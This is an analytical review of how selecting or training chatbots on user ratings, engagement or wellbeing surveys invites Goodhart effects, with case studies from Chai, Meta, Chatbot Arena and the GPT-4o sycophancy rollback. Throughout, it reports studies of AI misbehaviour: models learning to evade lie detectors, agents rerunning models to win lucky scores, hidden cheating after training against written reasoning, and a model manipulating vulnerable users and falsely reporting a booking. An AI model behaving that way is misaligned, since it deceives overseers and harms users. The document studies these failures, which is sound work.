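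Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras for the reward. Under selection, these agents could be the company's own teams. If a team's bonus depends on winning the wellbeing trial, and the survey goes out on day 28, the team might design its version to send every user an encouraging message on day 27.

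Under training, the agent could be the assistant itself, if it knew about the survey and pursued a high score. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak for such strategies, and warned that their curves might not hold for models capable of them. An assistant with no aims can also learn to influence users' answers, because replies that do so earn more reward. That would be causal Goodhart, since the replies would raise the score directly.

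### Is rejecting failures different from training to pass?

In 2025, alignment researchers debated whether using a test to reject models is fundamentally different from training models to pass it. The argument for a difference starts with a developer who has a list of training ideas, 10% of which produce a good model, and a test that correctly classifies 90% of good models and 90% of bad ones.

Out of 100 models, 10 are good and 90 are bad. Nine good models and nine bad ones pass. A developer who discards every failure and tries another idea will therefore end up with a good model half the time, after an average of 5.6 attempts.

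Suppose the developer instead changes the training objective to penalize failing the test. If a small change to the weights can make a bad model pass without making it good, training will probably find that change. Every model then passes, but still only 10% are good.

The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, but the 10% is a guess about what training would do, and it assumes that faking the result is much easier than becoming good. The 50% also assumes that the developer picks each new idea without looking at earlier scores. A developer who uses those scores to design a better-scoring model is optimizing for the test too, though more slowly than training would.

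The reply to this argument is that training on a test changes two things at once. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a good model after a pass = odds before the test × (share of good models that pass ÷ share of bad models that pass).

In the example, the odds that a model is good are 1 to 9 before the test, and the ratio is 9, so the odds after a pass are even. Training on the test will usually lower the ratio, but it may also raise the share of good models. If it made 60% of models good, the developer would do better than 50% even if every model now passed. If it made only 30% good and cut the ratio to 2, 46% of the models that passed would be good, slightly worse than the 50% from only rejecting failures. With a ratio of 2, training would have to make one third of models good to match that 50%.

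Training on the test is most likely to help before a model is capable enough to fake the result. It also reduces the number of attempts needed, which matters if each one is expensive. But training on some tests does harm. For example, rewarding a model for admitting few mistakes favours models that hide them.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that training a model against a lie detector can make it honest or teach it to evade the detector. They built a detector that reads a model's internal activity and used it to help label about 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive responses. The labels ranked the truth above lies that the detector caught but below lies that it missed. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, the model lied in more than 85% of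 its responses and nearly always evaded the detector. When the detector caught 95%, the model lied in 8% of its responses.

A strong KL penalty also kept the model honest, even with a detector that caught only about 70% of lies. Training on fixed pairs of responses did too, which gives the model less opportunity to learn what fools the detector. With that method, fewer than a quarter of responses were lies at realistic detection rates.

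The experiment was designed to make undetected lies the most rewarding choice, and its models were already fairly honest at the start, so the exact thresholds may not apply elsewhere. A wellbeing questionnaire is far less accurate about any single response than these detectors were. This makes it a poor training target, but it also slows training, because the model would need data from many users to learn any habit, whether deceptive or helpful.

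### The same argument with a wellbeing trial

A developer can turn a noisy measure of wellbeing into a pass or fail by setting a pass mark. Suppose that 20% of new versions raise wellbeing by 0.05 SD and the rest have no effect. A version passes if its users' average score is at least 1.64 standard errors above that of the current version's users. With about 5,000 users on each side, 80% of the helpful versions pass and 5% of the useless ones. Out of 100 versions, 16 helpful and 4 useless ones pass, so 80% of passing versions help.

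Releasing the first version to pass is safer than releasing the highest scorer. If one passing version in 100 owes its result to a trick worth 0.3 SD, a developer who releases the first to pass will pick that version 1% of the time. A developer who collects 100 passing versions and releases the highest scorer will pick it almost every time. However, a developer who releases the first to pass gives up some of the real benefit of choosing the best.

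The 80% figure also depends on the versions being unrelated. Suppose five versions come from the same training recipe, so that either all of them help or none does. The developer tests them in turn, and the first four fail before the fifth passes. If the versions were unrelated, the fifth would still have an 80% chance of helping. Here, the four failures are also evidence against the fifth, and its chance of helping is less than 1%. Real candidates will usually fall between these two cases.

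Repeatedly testing a single version is the extreme case. A useless version with a 5% chance of passing each trial has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. The developer can correct for this by pooling the results of all ten trials.

AI agents have already tried to exploit this kind of luck. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy. A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 proposed methods as cheating. In 26 of those cases, the agent had run the same model again in the hope of a higher score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

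The odds formula also applies to training on wellbeing. In the trial above, helpful versions are 16 times as likely to pass as useless ones. Suppose training on the questionnaire made 60% of versions helpful, but 90% of the helpful versions and 50% of the useless ones then passed. About 73% of passing versions would help, compared with 80% under selection alone. Training would need to make at least 69% of versions helpful to match selection. Training might still be worth doing below that share if each helpful version helped much more than under selection. Nobody has measured these shares for wellbeing, so a developer would have to find them out before the formula could help show which use is better.

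### What each use lets a developer see

A developer who trains on thumbs-up ratings and uses wellbeing only to choose between versions has an independent check on the ratings. If a new version gets better ratings than the old one but its users are worse off a month later, the training reward has gone wrong.

Once the questionnaire becomes the reward, it no longer provides this check, because its score should rise whether the assistant is helping people or has only found a way to raise their answers. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, in which training against a model's written reasoning made words associated with cheating 61% less common, while signs of actual cheating became 26% more common.

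The developer then needs a held-out measure, one that plays no part in training. With the user's permission, the developer could ask a friend or relative how the user has been. Friends and relatives don't normally see the user's conversations, so the assistant has little direct influence over their answers, but they may not notice a modest change. The developer could also survey the user again after six months. That would show whether the benefit lasted, but using the same questionnaire would repeat any errors in the first survey, such as giving too much weight to sleep.

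A held-out measure also needs enough users. Suppose that training raises the questionnaire score by 0.10 SD, and that friends' reports reflect half of any real improvement. If the whole gain is real, their reports should rise by 0.05 SD, and detecting that with 80% power takes 6,280 friends per version. With 500 per version, the standard error would be 0.063 SD, larger than the expected effect, so finding no improvement would be very weak evidence against a real gain.

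Optimizing for several measures may reduce the problem. Chen and colleagues gave one team of agents a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it is reading. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks that the team had not seen, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). The agents never saw the test questions, so repeated scoring alone had made the method specific to one benchmark.

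In the main experiment, the agents had to improve a model on three to five benchmarks at once, and the combined score fell to zero if any benchmark failed to improve. For all ten problems, the top method also beat the original model on a held-out benchmark. This suggests that a developer should combine several kinds of wellbeing measure before optimizing, though the agents were fixing specific faults in small models, mostly of 2 to 4 billion parameters.

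The top-ranked method did little better than one from the middle of the ranking. On a separate audit of prompt injection, where lower scores are safer, the original model scored 8.7, the middle method 2.5 and the top method 2.1. On deception, the top method did no better than the middle one. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each problem and treat the pattern as an open question, but it is consistent with preferring to set a minimum score rather than pick the highest scorer.

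Their design also shows how a held-out measure can lose its independence. They used the held-out benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so it became part of the selection. They relied on the audit as the final test because it had not influenced any choice.

### How repeated selection wears a measure out

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) study the reuse of a measure in competitions on Kaggle, a website where contestants predict hidden labels and see their scores on a public leaderboard. They describe an attack that requires no understanding of the problem. A contestant submits many sets of random yes-or-no guesses, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote.

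With 4,000 hidden labels and 400 random submissions, the best single submission would appear to be about 52% accurate and the combination about 57%. Both would be 50% accurate on new labels. The overestimate from combining k submissions grows roughly with √k, while the overestimate from picking the best grows only with √(log k). Learning from every score therefore makes a measure unreliable much faster than using the scores only to pick the best submission.

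Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise, the contestant sees the old score again. They proved that the error then grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, k, and at most in proportion to (log(k)/n)^(1/3) for n labels.

Reuse doesn't always cause serious problems. In a Kaggle contest with 1,785 valid submissions, Blum and Hardt found little overfitting, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. They suggest that people who only check whether their latest attempt clearly beats their previous best already follow the Ladder's rule in effect.

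A developer who scores every new candidate against one stored set of survey answers risks overfitting to that set, just as a Kaggle contestant can overfit to the leaderboard by submitting repeatedly. Monthly A/B tests are safer because each one has new users.

A dispute about Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous AI responses, shows how much difference new users make. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. The researchers also entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

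Arena, the organization that runs the leaderboard, replied that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error. It estimated the bias at only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said the bias fades as new people vote. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that a leaderboard is meant for choosing truly better versions, and that only the part of the lead due to luck is a bias.

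Arena is right about the identical copies. Their 17-point gap is only about 1.1 standard errors, so it shows that luck can move a model past several rivals, but not that the effect is large. Fresh votes remove luck, so as a precaution Arena said it would mark a score as provisional until 2,000 of them had come in if the company had tested more than ten versions at once. A fresh trial of the winning assistant version would serve the same purpose.

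New voters cannot correct a difference between what wins votes and what makes a good model. Singh and colleagues found that adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about the leaderboard itself. Both sides have a stake, since Arena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters models on it.

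Testing on new users also doesn't remove the errors in a wellbeing questionnaire. In the bedtime example, each choice among five versions adds about 0.005 SD to the score without any improvement in wellbeing. After twelve monthly choices, the score would be up by 0.31 SD, of which 0.25 SD would be real and 0.06 SD would not. The real share could also shrink. If the developer has already found most of the real improvements, their spread might fall to 0.005 SD while the spread of questionnaire-only effects stays at 0.01 SD. Only 20% of each new gain would then be real, however many people answered.

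The Ladder suggests one way to slow this down. The developer replaces the current version only when another clearly beats it, and tells the engineers which version won but not the detailed scores. The drawback is that some small, real improvements never reach users, and engineers learn less about why a version worked.

Some alignment researchers would also train on almost none of their measures, use some to choose between approaches, and save the best for judging whether the whole effort is failing. For wellbeing, a developer could choose versions by the monthly questionnaire and look at friends' reports only once a year.

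## What happened when user outcomes decided which chatbot was released?

Several companies have used data on their users' behaviour to choose or train chatbots. They measured engagement, ratings or retention, mostly over days, rather than wellbeing. Their experience still shows how selection and training work on real products, where deadlines and competitors also influence the choice.

### Chai and 30-day retention

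Chai runs an app where people talk with chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes an attempt to raise the share of users who were still active 30 days after their first conversation. Measuring that share was slow and expensive because a group of users had to stay with one unchanged chatbot for a month, so the researchers used average conversation length as a proxy.

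Researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user would keep talking after a response, and used it to pick the best of four replies to each message. A first A/B test compared conversation lengths over about 12 hours. Only systems that beat the previous best went on to a 30-day retention test, with at least 10,000 new users in each group. The method lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%.

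Screening candidates with a quick test saves months, but it eliminates any version that would have done well only on a slower test. A chatbot that people kept returning to because it solved their problems quickly would have failed Chai's first round. A developer who used ratings to decide which versions entered a wellbeing trial could also eliminate versions that would have improved wellbeing but were rated poorly.

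### Love reactions at Meta

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, can leave a heart, or "love reaction", on a response. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the assistant to earn more hearts. They chose hearts partly because new users who left them were more likely to be active 8 to 14 days after their first day. This link was stronger than the one for thumbs-up ratings, and it held after the researchers adjusted for how much people had used the assistant on their first day.

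But this was only a correlation. People who already enjoy talking to an assistant may both leave more hearts and return more often, so getting other users to leave more hearts would not necessarily make them return more often.

Only about one message in 1,000 received a love reaction. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would receive one, then checked it against ten earlier chatbot versions that had not been trained on its scores. The versions' average scores on a fixed set of prompts had a 0.95 correlation with their rates of love reactions in A/B tests. The reward model was therefore very good at comparing versions, and Han and colleagues suggest using it, alongside other checks, to block releases that users would like less.

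They then used it as a training reward. Three versions had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but gave the love reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the 0.1 version received 9.7% more hearts than the 0 version, and the 0.3 version received 28% more. Hearts are so rare that 28% more means about 28 extra per 100,000 messages. The 95% confidence interval for the 9.7% increase runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, and would probably be wider if the calculation had allowed for some users sending many prompts.

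Both trained versions sounded more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the strongest love reward also began to say goodbye for no reason. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so responses in the training data that contained "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The share of responses with "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% in the middle version and 2.8% in the third. When one user typed gibberish several times, the assistant answered each message with a farewell. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% in the middle version and 16% in the third.

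The reward model correctly predicted that users would leave more hearts, but hearts became a worse sign of a good conversation once the assistant was optimized to get them. A model that predicted wellbeing scores perfectly could fail the same way if people's answers stopped reflecting how they were doing.

Han and colleagues list retention as a possible future training target, but warn that very long-term signals can be much harder to model.

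### CharacterFlywheel

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), by another Meta team, is an unusually detailed record of repeated training and testing. It covers 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and deployed eight more by April 2025.

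Training and selection used different measures. For training, annotators chose the more engaging of two responses, and reward models learned to predict their choices. Each new version went through supervised fine-tuning, a small round of preference training and then reinforcement learning against a reward model. The team then tested it against the current version for seven days, usually giving each version 10% of traffic.

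The two main outcomes in these A/B tests were engagement breadth, the average share of days on which a user was active, and engagement depth, the average amount of activity among users who were active at all. Depth can mislead on its own because it rises if the least interested users leave, even if the others do no more than before.

The table shows results for the eight versions deployed after launch. The win rate is how often a reward model preferred the new version's response to the old one's, so 50% means no difference. The team calculated it separately for traffic from real users and internal traffic.

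| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
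| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions improved both outcomes. In their detailed results, only six did, because version 8 slightly reduced breadth and version 12 reduced depth. The reduction for version 8 was well within the margin of error. Five of the seven gains on each outcome were statistically significant.

If every gain had lasted, the eight changes would have compounded to raise breadth by about 21% and depth by about 74%. A seven-day test cannot show whether they did, and in the steering trial by Kirk and colleagues, engagement gains faded within a month.

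The tests also measured each version as a whole, including features that had little to do with how the model talked. Version 9 introduced image generation, which by itself raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version, about as much as version 9 gained in total.

### Why version 12 failed

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user traffic of any version, 70.7%, but engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. Nie and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had pushed the model toward responses that the reward model scored unreliably. The A/B test revealed this because it measured something the reward model had not scored.

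Afterwards, the team set a ceiling of 65% on the reward-model win rate, with 60% as the ideal. This is a simple way to limit optimization pressure, but the evidence for setting the ceiling at 65% is weak. Versions 11 and 14 also exceeded 65% on user traffic, and they had the two largest gains in breadth. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, but their results put version 14 at 68.1%.

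Version 12 stands out more clearly in the difference between the two win rates. Its win rate was 27 points higher on user traffic than on internal traffic, while the next largest gap was 11 points, for version 14. The team now also treats a large gap as a warning. But there was only one clear failure, so many different rules would fit the results equally well.

Nie and colleagues count version 12 among the deployed models despite its poor result in the A/B test, so the test did not work as a veto. They describe using the result to improve how they trained later versions, rather than going back to version 11.

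### User signals that the team kept out of reinforcement learning

Nie and colleagues tried five signals from users: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a love reaction, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. They kept two, continuing and thumbs-up, and used them only for rejection sampling. In this method, a model writes several responses to a prompt, and the best-scoring one, if its score is high enough, becomes an example for the next version to imitate.

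They decided against using the signals directly in reinforcement learning for four reasons:

- Users often gave no thumbs-up to a useful clarifying question, but did give one to the final answer. A model trained on thumbs-up ratings would therefore learn to give long answers instead of asking questions.
- Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common.
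- Some uses, such as romantic role-play, had a very different proportion of positive ratings from others, such as image generation. A reward model could predict ratings from the type of conversation without judging the response.
- The reward models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

Nie and colleagues say that how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning is an open question. All four problems arose with feedback that arrived within minutes and was attached to a particular response. These problems would probably be worse with a wellbeing score that arrived a month later and applied to 300 responses.

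Removing a bias from the reward does not always remove it from the model. In one experiment, the team deleted every emoji from the responses before the reward model scored them. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

The team's reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on comparisons up to 23 September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of comparisons from that batch, but on only 57.2% from the 18 October batch. For comparisons that annotators made while chatting with a character, agreement fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is no better than chance. A developer who waited a month for wellbeing outcomes would always train on data about a month old. What helps people may change more slowly than what annotators find engaging, but nobody has measured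 the difference.

When the team trained the same starting model on prompts from the latest version's conversations instead of older prompts, depth was 10.6% higher and breadth was 1.6% higher.

One result is more encouraging for training on noisy outcomes. Reward models trained on a single annotator's opinion of each pair did about as well as models trained only on pairs where three annotators agreed. On pairs with unanimous answers, both were right about 71% of the time, compared with 67% for an untrained model. When the researchers tested the models on single opinions instead, the improvement from training almost disappeared, so noisy labels were good enough for training but not for testing whether it had worked. A user's wellbeing a month later is a much noisier label than one annotator's opinion, so this result may not apply to it.

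Nie and colleagues list wellbeing, entertainment and social connection among the purposes of conversations with these characters, but their A/B tests measured only engagement. The 74% gain in depth could have come from people who were enjoying themselves or from people who were becoming lonelier.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, failed in both training and selection. The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback and memory, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. In an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

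Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about this and related events for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. The company then gave these to some users in an A/B test. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

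This fits OpenAI's own description of its A/B tests. Neither account mentions how long the test ran, how large HH's lead was, or any measure of how users were doing.

HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. The release process had no specific test for sycophancy, so OpenAI weighed these doubts against good scores on almost everything else. It released HH because the users who had tried it liked it.

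The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. Users soon complained of absurd flattery, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the system prompt that night as a quick fix and began a full rollback to the previous version on Monday.

The A/B test could not correct for the bias in training because it had much the same bias. OpenAI had just added thumbs ratings to the reward, and it also used them, among other measures, to judge the new version. A version trained to please people in the moment would do well on a test of whether it pleased them. The expert testers were a more independent check, but their judgement had less influence on the release decision.

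Going back to the previous version, GG, did not solve the problem either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The company could choose only among existing versions, and none combined the newer abilities with less flattery.

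### Would a wellbeing trial have caught it?

A wellbeing trial might have caught the problem, depending on what it asked users. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the sycophantic version left users 0.20 SD less satisfied with their social interactions than the neutral version did. A trial with about 400 users per version would usually detect a difference of that size. But the versions did not differ in how good people felt in general, so a questionnaire about mood could have missed the problem.

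Rare but severe harm would be harder to find. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The cases were not limited to HH, which was available for only a few days, and they do not show how often any version caused a crisis.

OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a new version lowered wellbeing by 2 SD in that share of users and did not affect the rest, the average would fall by only 0.0014 SD. Detecting that drop would take about 8 million completed questionnaires per version, so the 10 million follow-ups in the running example would not be enough to compare two versions.

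Counting the cases directly would require far fewer users. If a version doubled the rate of such signs from 0.07% to 0.14%, about 34,000 users per version would be enough to detect it. The developer would have to look for the signs in conversations, because people in a crisis may not answer a survey. A developer choosing by average wellbeing would therefore still need a separate check for serious harm.

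### What OpenAI changed in its release criteria

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers and sometimes let volunteers try an update early. Under this policy, the testers' doubts could have been enough to stop HH.

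In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, OpenAI promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when collecting and using feedback. OpenAI did not explain there how it would measure long-term satisfaction, or whether it would use the measure to train models, to choose which version to release, or both.

After updating GPT-5 in October 2025, OpenAI expanded its standard safety tests for future models to cover emotional reliance on AI and mental health emergencies that do not involve suicide. In the emotional reliance test, another model checks responses for content that breaks OpenAI's rules on unhealthy dependence or attachment.

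This test measures what the assistant writes, not how its users are doing later. It resembles the per-turn markers that Anderson and colleagues propose and, like them, needs to be validated against later outcomes. When OpenAI later added safety summaries to help ChatGPT recognize risks that emerge over time, it reported internal tests and users' preferences between responses.

Engagement also remained a company goal. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, announced to staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. His announcement linked to a memo that set a target of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Even if a safety test can block a version that behaves badly, a target like this still favours whichever remaining version brings people back most often.

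Users can also pressure a company to keep a version. OpenAI had planned to retire GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, which OpenAI described as less sycophantic and better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. As Fortune (2026) reports, users protested, and within days Altman said paying customers could keep GPT-4o. In early 2026 OpenAI again moved to retire it, and users objected again.

### Wellbeing as a stated aim

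None of these accounts describes a developer using measurements of users' wellbeing to choose or train a chatbot. The clearest promise to use wellbeing as a release criterion concerned Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated videos that OpenAI launched in autumn 2025. In *Sora update #1*, Altman wrote that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that Sora had made their lives better. He said that if they did not, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if those failed, it would close the service. He also listed periodic checks on users' mood and wellbeing among the safeguards already in place.

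This would have been a form of version selection, with a single version and the option of withdrawing it. But the test had serious weaknesses. Users would have had to guess how their lives would have gone without Sora, whereas an experiment could have compared them with people who did not have the app. The test might have missed people who had already left because they disliked the app. Sora could also have passed if 51% of users felt slightly better off and 49% felt much worse off.

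In March 2026, just under six months after the launch, OpenAI announced that it was closing the app (AP, 2026). In its statement in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), the company mentioned focus and growing demand for computing power, not users' wellbeing. The closure is therefore not evidence that OpenAI applied its six-month test.

Research on wellbeing has influenced ChatGPT in a more limited way. OpenAI's four-week study with MIT found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the safety researchers took from it the idea of encouraging breaks during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company did not take up the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. ChatGPT now suggests breaks,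 but the study found only a correlation between heavy use and poor outcomes, so it could not show that breaks would help.

Companies that make mental health apps may be the most likely to choose releases by users' wellbeing, since improving it is the apps' main purpose. Cachia and colleagues' trial of the Flourish app measured wellbeing over six weeks, but it compared the app with a waiting list. Its results could help a company decide whether to offer the app, but not which version of the chatbot to release.

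## Does choosing among versions remove the incentive to influence what users report?

Choosing among finished versions does not remove the incentive, because a version that happens to raise questionnaire scores is still more likely to be chosen, whether or not its users are better off. This is true even if the developer only chooses among versions and never trains the assistant to raise those scores.

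*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes revealed incentives from hidden ones. An incentive is present if a behaviour would raise the score. It is revealed to a learning process if that process would come to favour the behaviour, and hidden if it would not. In version selection, the incentive to influence users' reports is hidden from the assistant's training but revealed to the company's choice of version.

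### How a score can rise when wellbeing does not

Users' scores can rise because their standards have changed. Someone who rated an ordinary January 3 out of 5 might give an identical February a 4 because they now expect less. Health researchers call this response shift. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* describes three forms, in which people change their internal standards, how much each part of life matters to them, or their idea of what the question is about. According to *Response shifting*, a review of 14 qualitative studies, patients' standards shift partly because they compare themselves with people in poorer health. An assistant that often reminds users that others have it worse might therefore raise scores without improving anyone's life.

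Response shift can also hide an improvement. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* traces the term to 1979, when participants in a programme to reduce dogmatism rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although they said in interviews that it had helped. The researchers attributed this to a change in the standard by which participants judged themselves. Similarly, an assistant that helps someone recognize a bad relationship could lower their reported wellbeing.

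Users may also answer generously to please the assistant. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a long-standing theory that people apply social rules, such as politeness and reciprocity, to computers even when they know no person is there. The effect would probably be strongest if the assistant itself asked the questions. Its influence on answers to a questionnaire about sleep and mood emailed weeks later is unclear.

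Finally, unhappy users may leave, so only the happier ones answer. *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* (Jabir, Lin and colleagues, 2024) combined 41 trials of mental health chatbots and found that about 22% of people in the chatbot groups dropped out. In trials longer than eight weeks, their odds of dropping out were about 1.3 times those of the control groups. In shorter trials, their odds were about 1.2 times those of the control groups, but that difference could be due to chance. No personal characteristic reliably predicted who would leave, so the people who leave are not always the unhappiest.

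Selection can favour any of these effects only if one of the candidates already produces it, whereas training can introduce them by rewarding individual replies. Suppose 100 struggling users ask for help, and half get a patient reply and half a curt one. Neither reply changes how they feel, and all of them end the month 1 SD below average. All 50 who got the patient reply answer the questionnaire, but only 25 of the others do, because the rest have quit. The patient replies receive a total reward of −50 and the curt ones only −25, so training makes curt replies more common.

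### Experiments in which selection revealed a hidden incentive

Krueger and colleagues tested whether choosing among learners can reveal an incentive that ordinary training leaves hidden. They used population-based training, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%. Their models were tiny even for 2020, but the experiments clearly demonstrate the mechanism.

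In one test, a learner repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowered its reward by half a point on the current turn but raised it by a full point on the next. The researchers trained each learner to maximize only the current turn's reward, so it should always have defected. Under ordinary training, learners almost always did. When the researchers added selection among learners, many cooperated instead, especially in large populations with frequent selection.

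Cooperation here stood for a behavior the designers did not want, giving up reward now to change future conditions. The reward had not changed, but learners that had been cooperating were already collecting the benefits when the researchers compared scores, so those learners were selected and copied.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a type of article increased users' interest in it, and users became more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interested them. The recommender only had to predict clicks, but it could also become more accurate by making its users more predictable or by losing the ones who were hard to predict.

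The researchers trained 20 recommenders in a simulation and selected the most accurate every ten steps. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. Some drift also happened without selection, because the researchers had built it into the simulation. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate.

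The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment, so that when a learner changes its surroundings, the next learner gets the benefit. It reduced cooperation to nearly the ordinary level in most of the small tests, but did not noticeably reduce the drift in the news simulation. The researchers think this is because the copies had diverged, so the best recommendations in one were no longer the best in another.

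Context swapping, which moves users between versions so that no version gets credit for lasting changes in its own users, would also be a poor fit for wellbeing. Better wellbeing is itself a lasting change, so swapping would remove both the reward for influencing users' answers and the reward for helping them.

These results came from repeated selection, and a single choice among five versions would reveal much less. The news simulation ran for at least a few hundred steps, or at least 20 rounds of selection. A developer who chose a version every month would need almost two years to make that many choices.

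### What training on user feedback has produced

Training directly on users' reactions can produce much more elaborate influence. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the approval of simulated users. In each round, the model talked to these users and was then trained on the conversations they rated especially well or badly. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, to agree with extreme political opinions, and to say that it had booked a trip when the booking had failed.

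At first, harmful replies could win approval from all the simulated users. In the therapy-like conversations, the researchers then limited this vulnerability to a minority. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It identified the vulnerable users from background details, such as signs that they depended on the chatbot. The result held even when the descriptions no longer called these users gullible.

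Safeguards helped only partly. Adding safety examples made little difference, even when they were up to 75% of the training data. When another model filtered out harmful conversations, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and they showed none when only 2% of users were susceptible.

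Williams and colleagues used simulated users, who rated replies during the conversation. A questionnaire a month later would catch some of this behaviour, since a traveller without a ticket would have found out by then. But someone who had come to depend on the assistant might still be pleased with it. The researchers also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps. This was unstable and did not make the behaviour noticeably worse, which they attributed to weaknesses in their training method. Training on 300 responses spread over a month would be much harder.

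Selection and training also differ most when influence is aimed at a small group. Suppose that a habit raises reported wellbeing by 0.35 SD in 2% of users and has no effect on the rest. The average rises by 0.007 SD, so the habit would rarely determine which version is chosen. Training can compare different replies to the same kind of user, and the other 98% add no noise to that comparison. If the assistant could recognize the group, the idealized calculation used earlier for training implies that this habit would be about as easy to learn as one that raised everyone's score by 0.05 SD.

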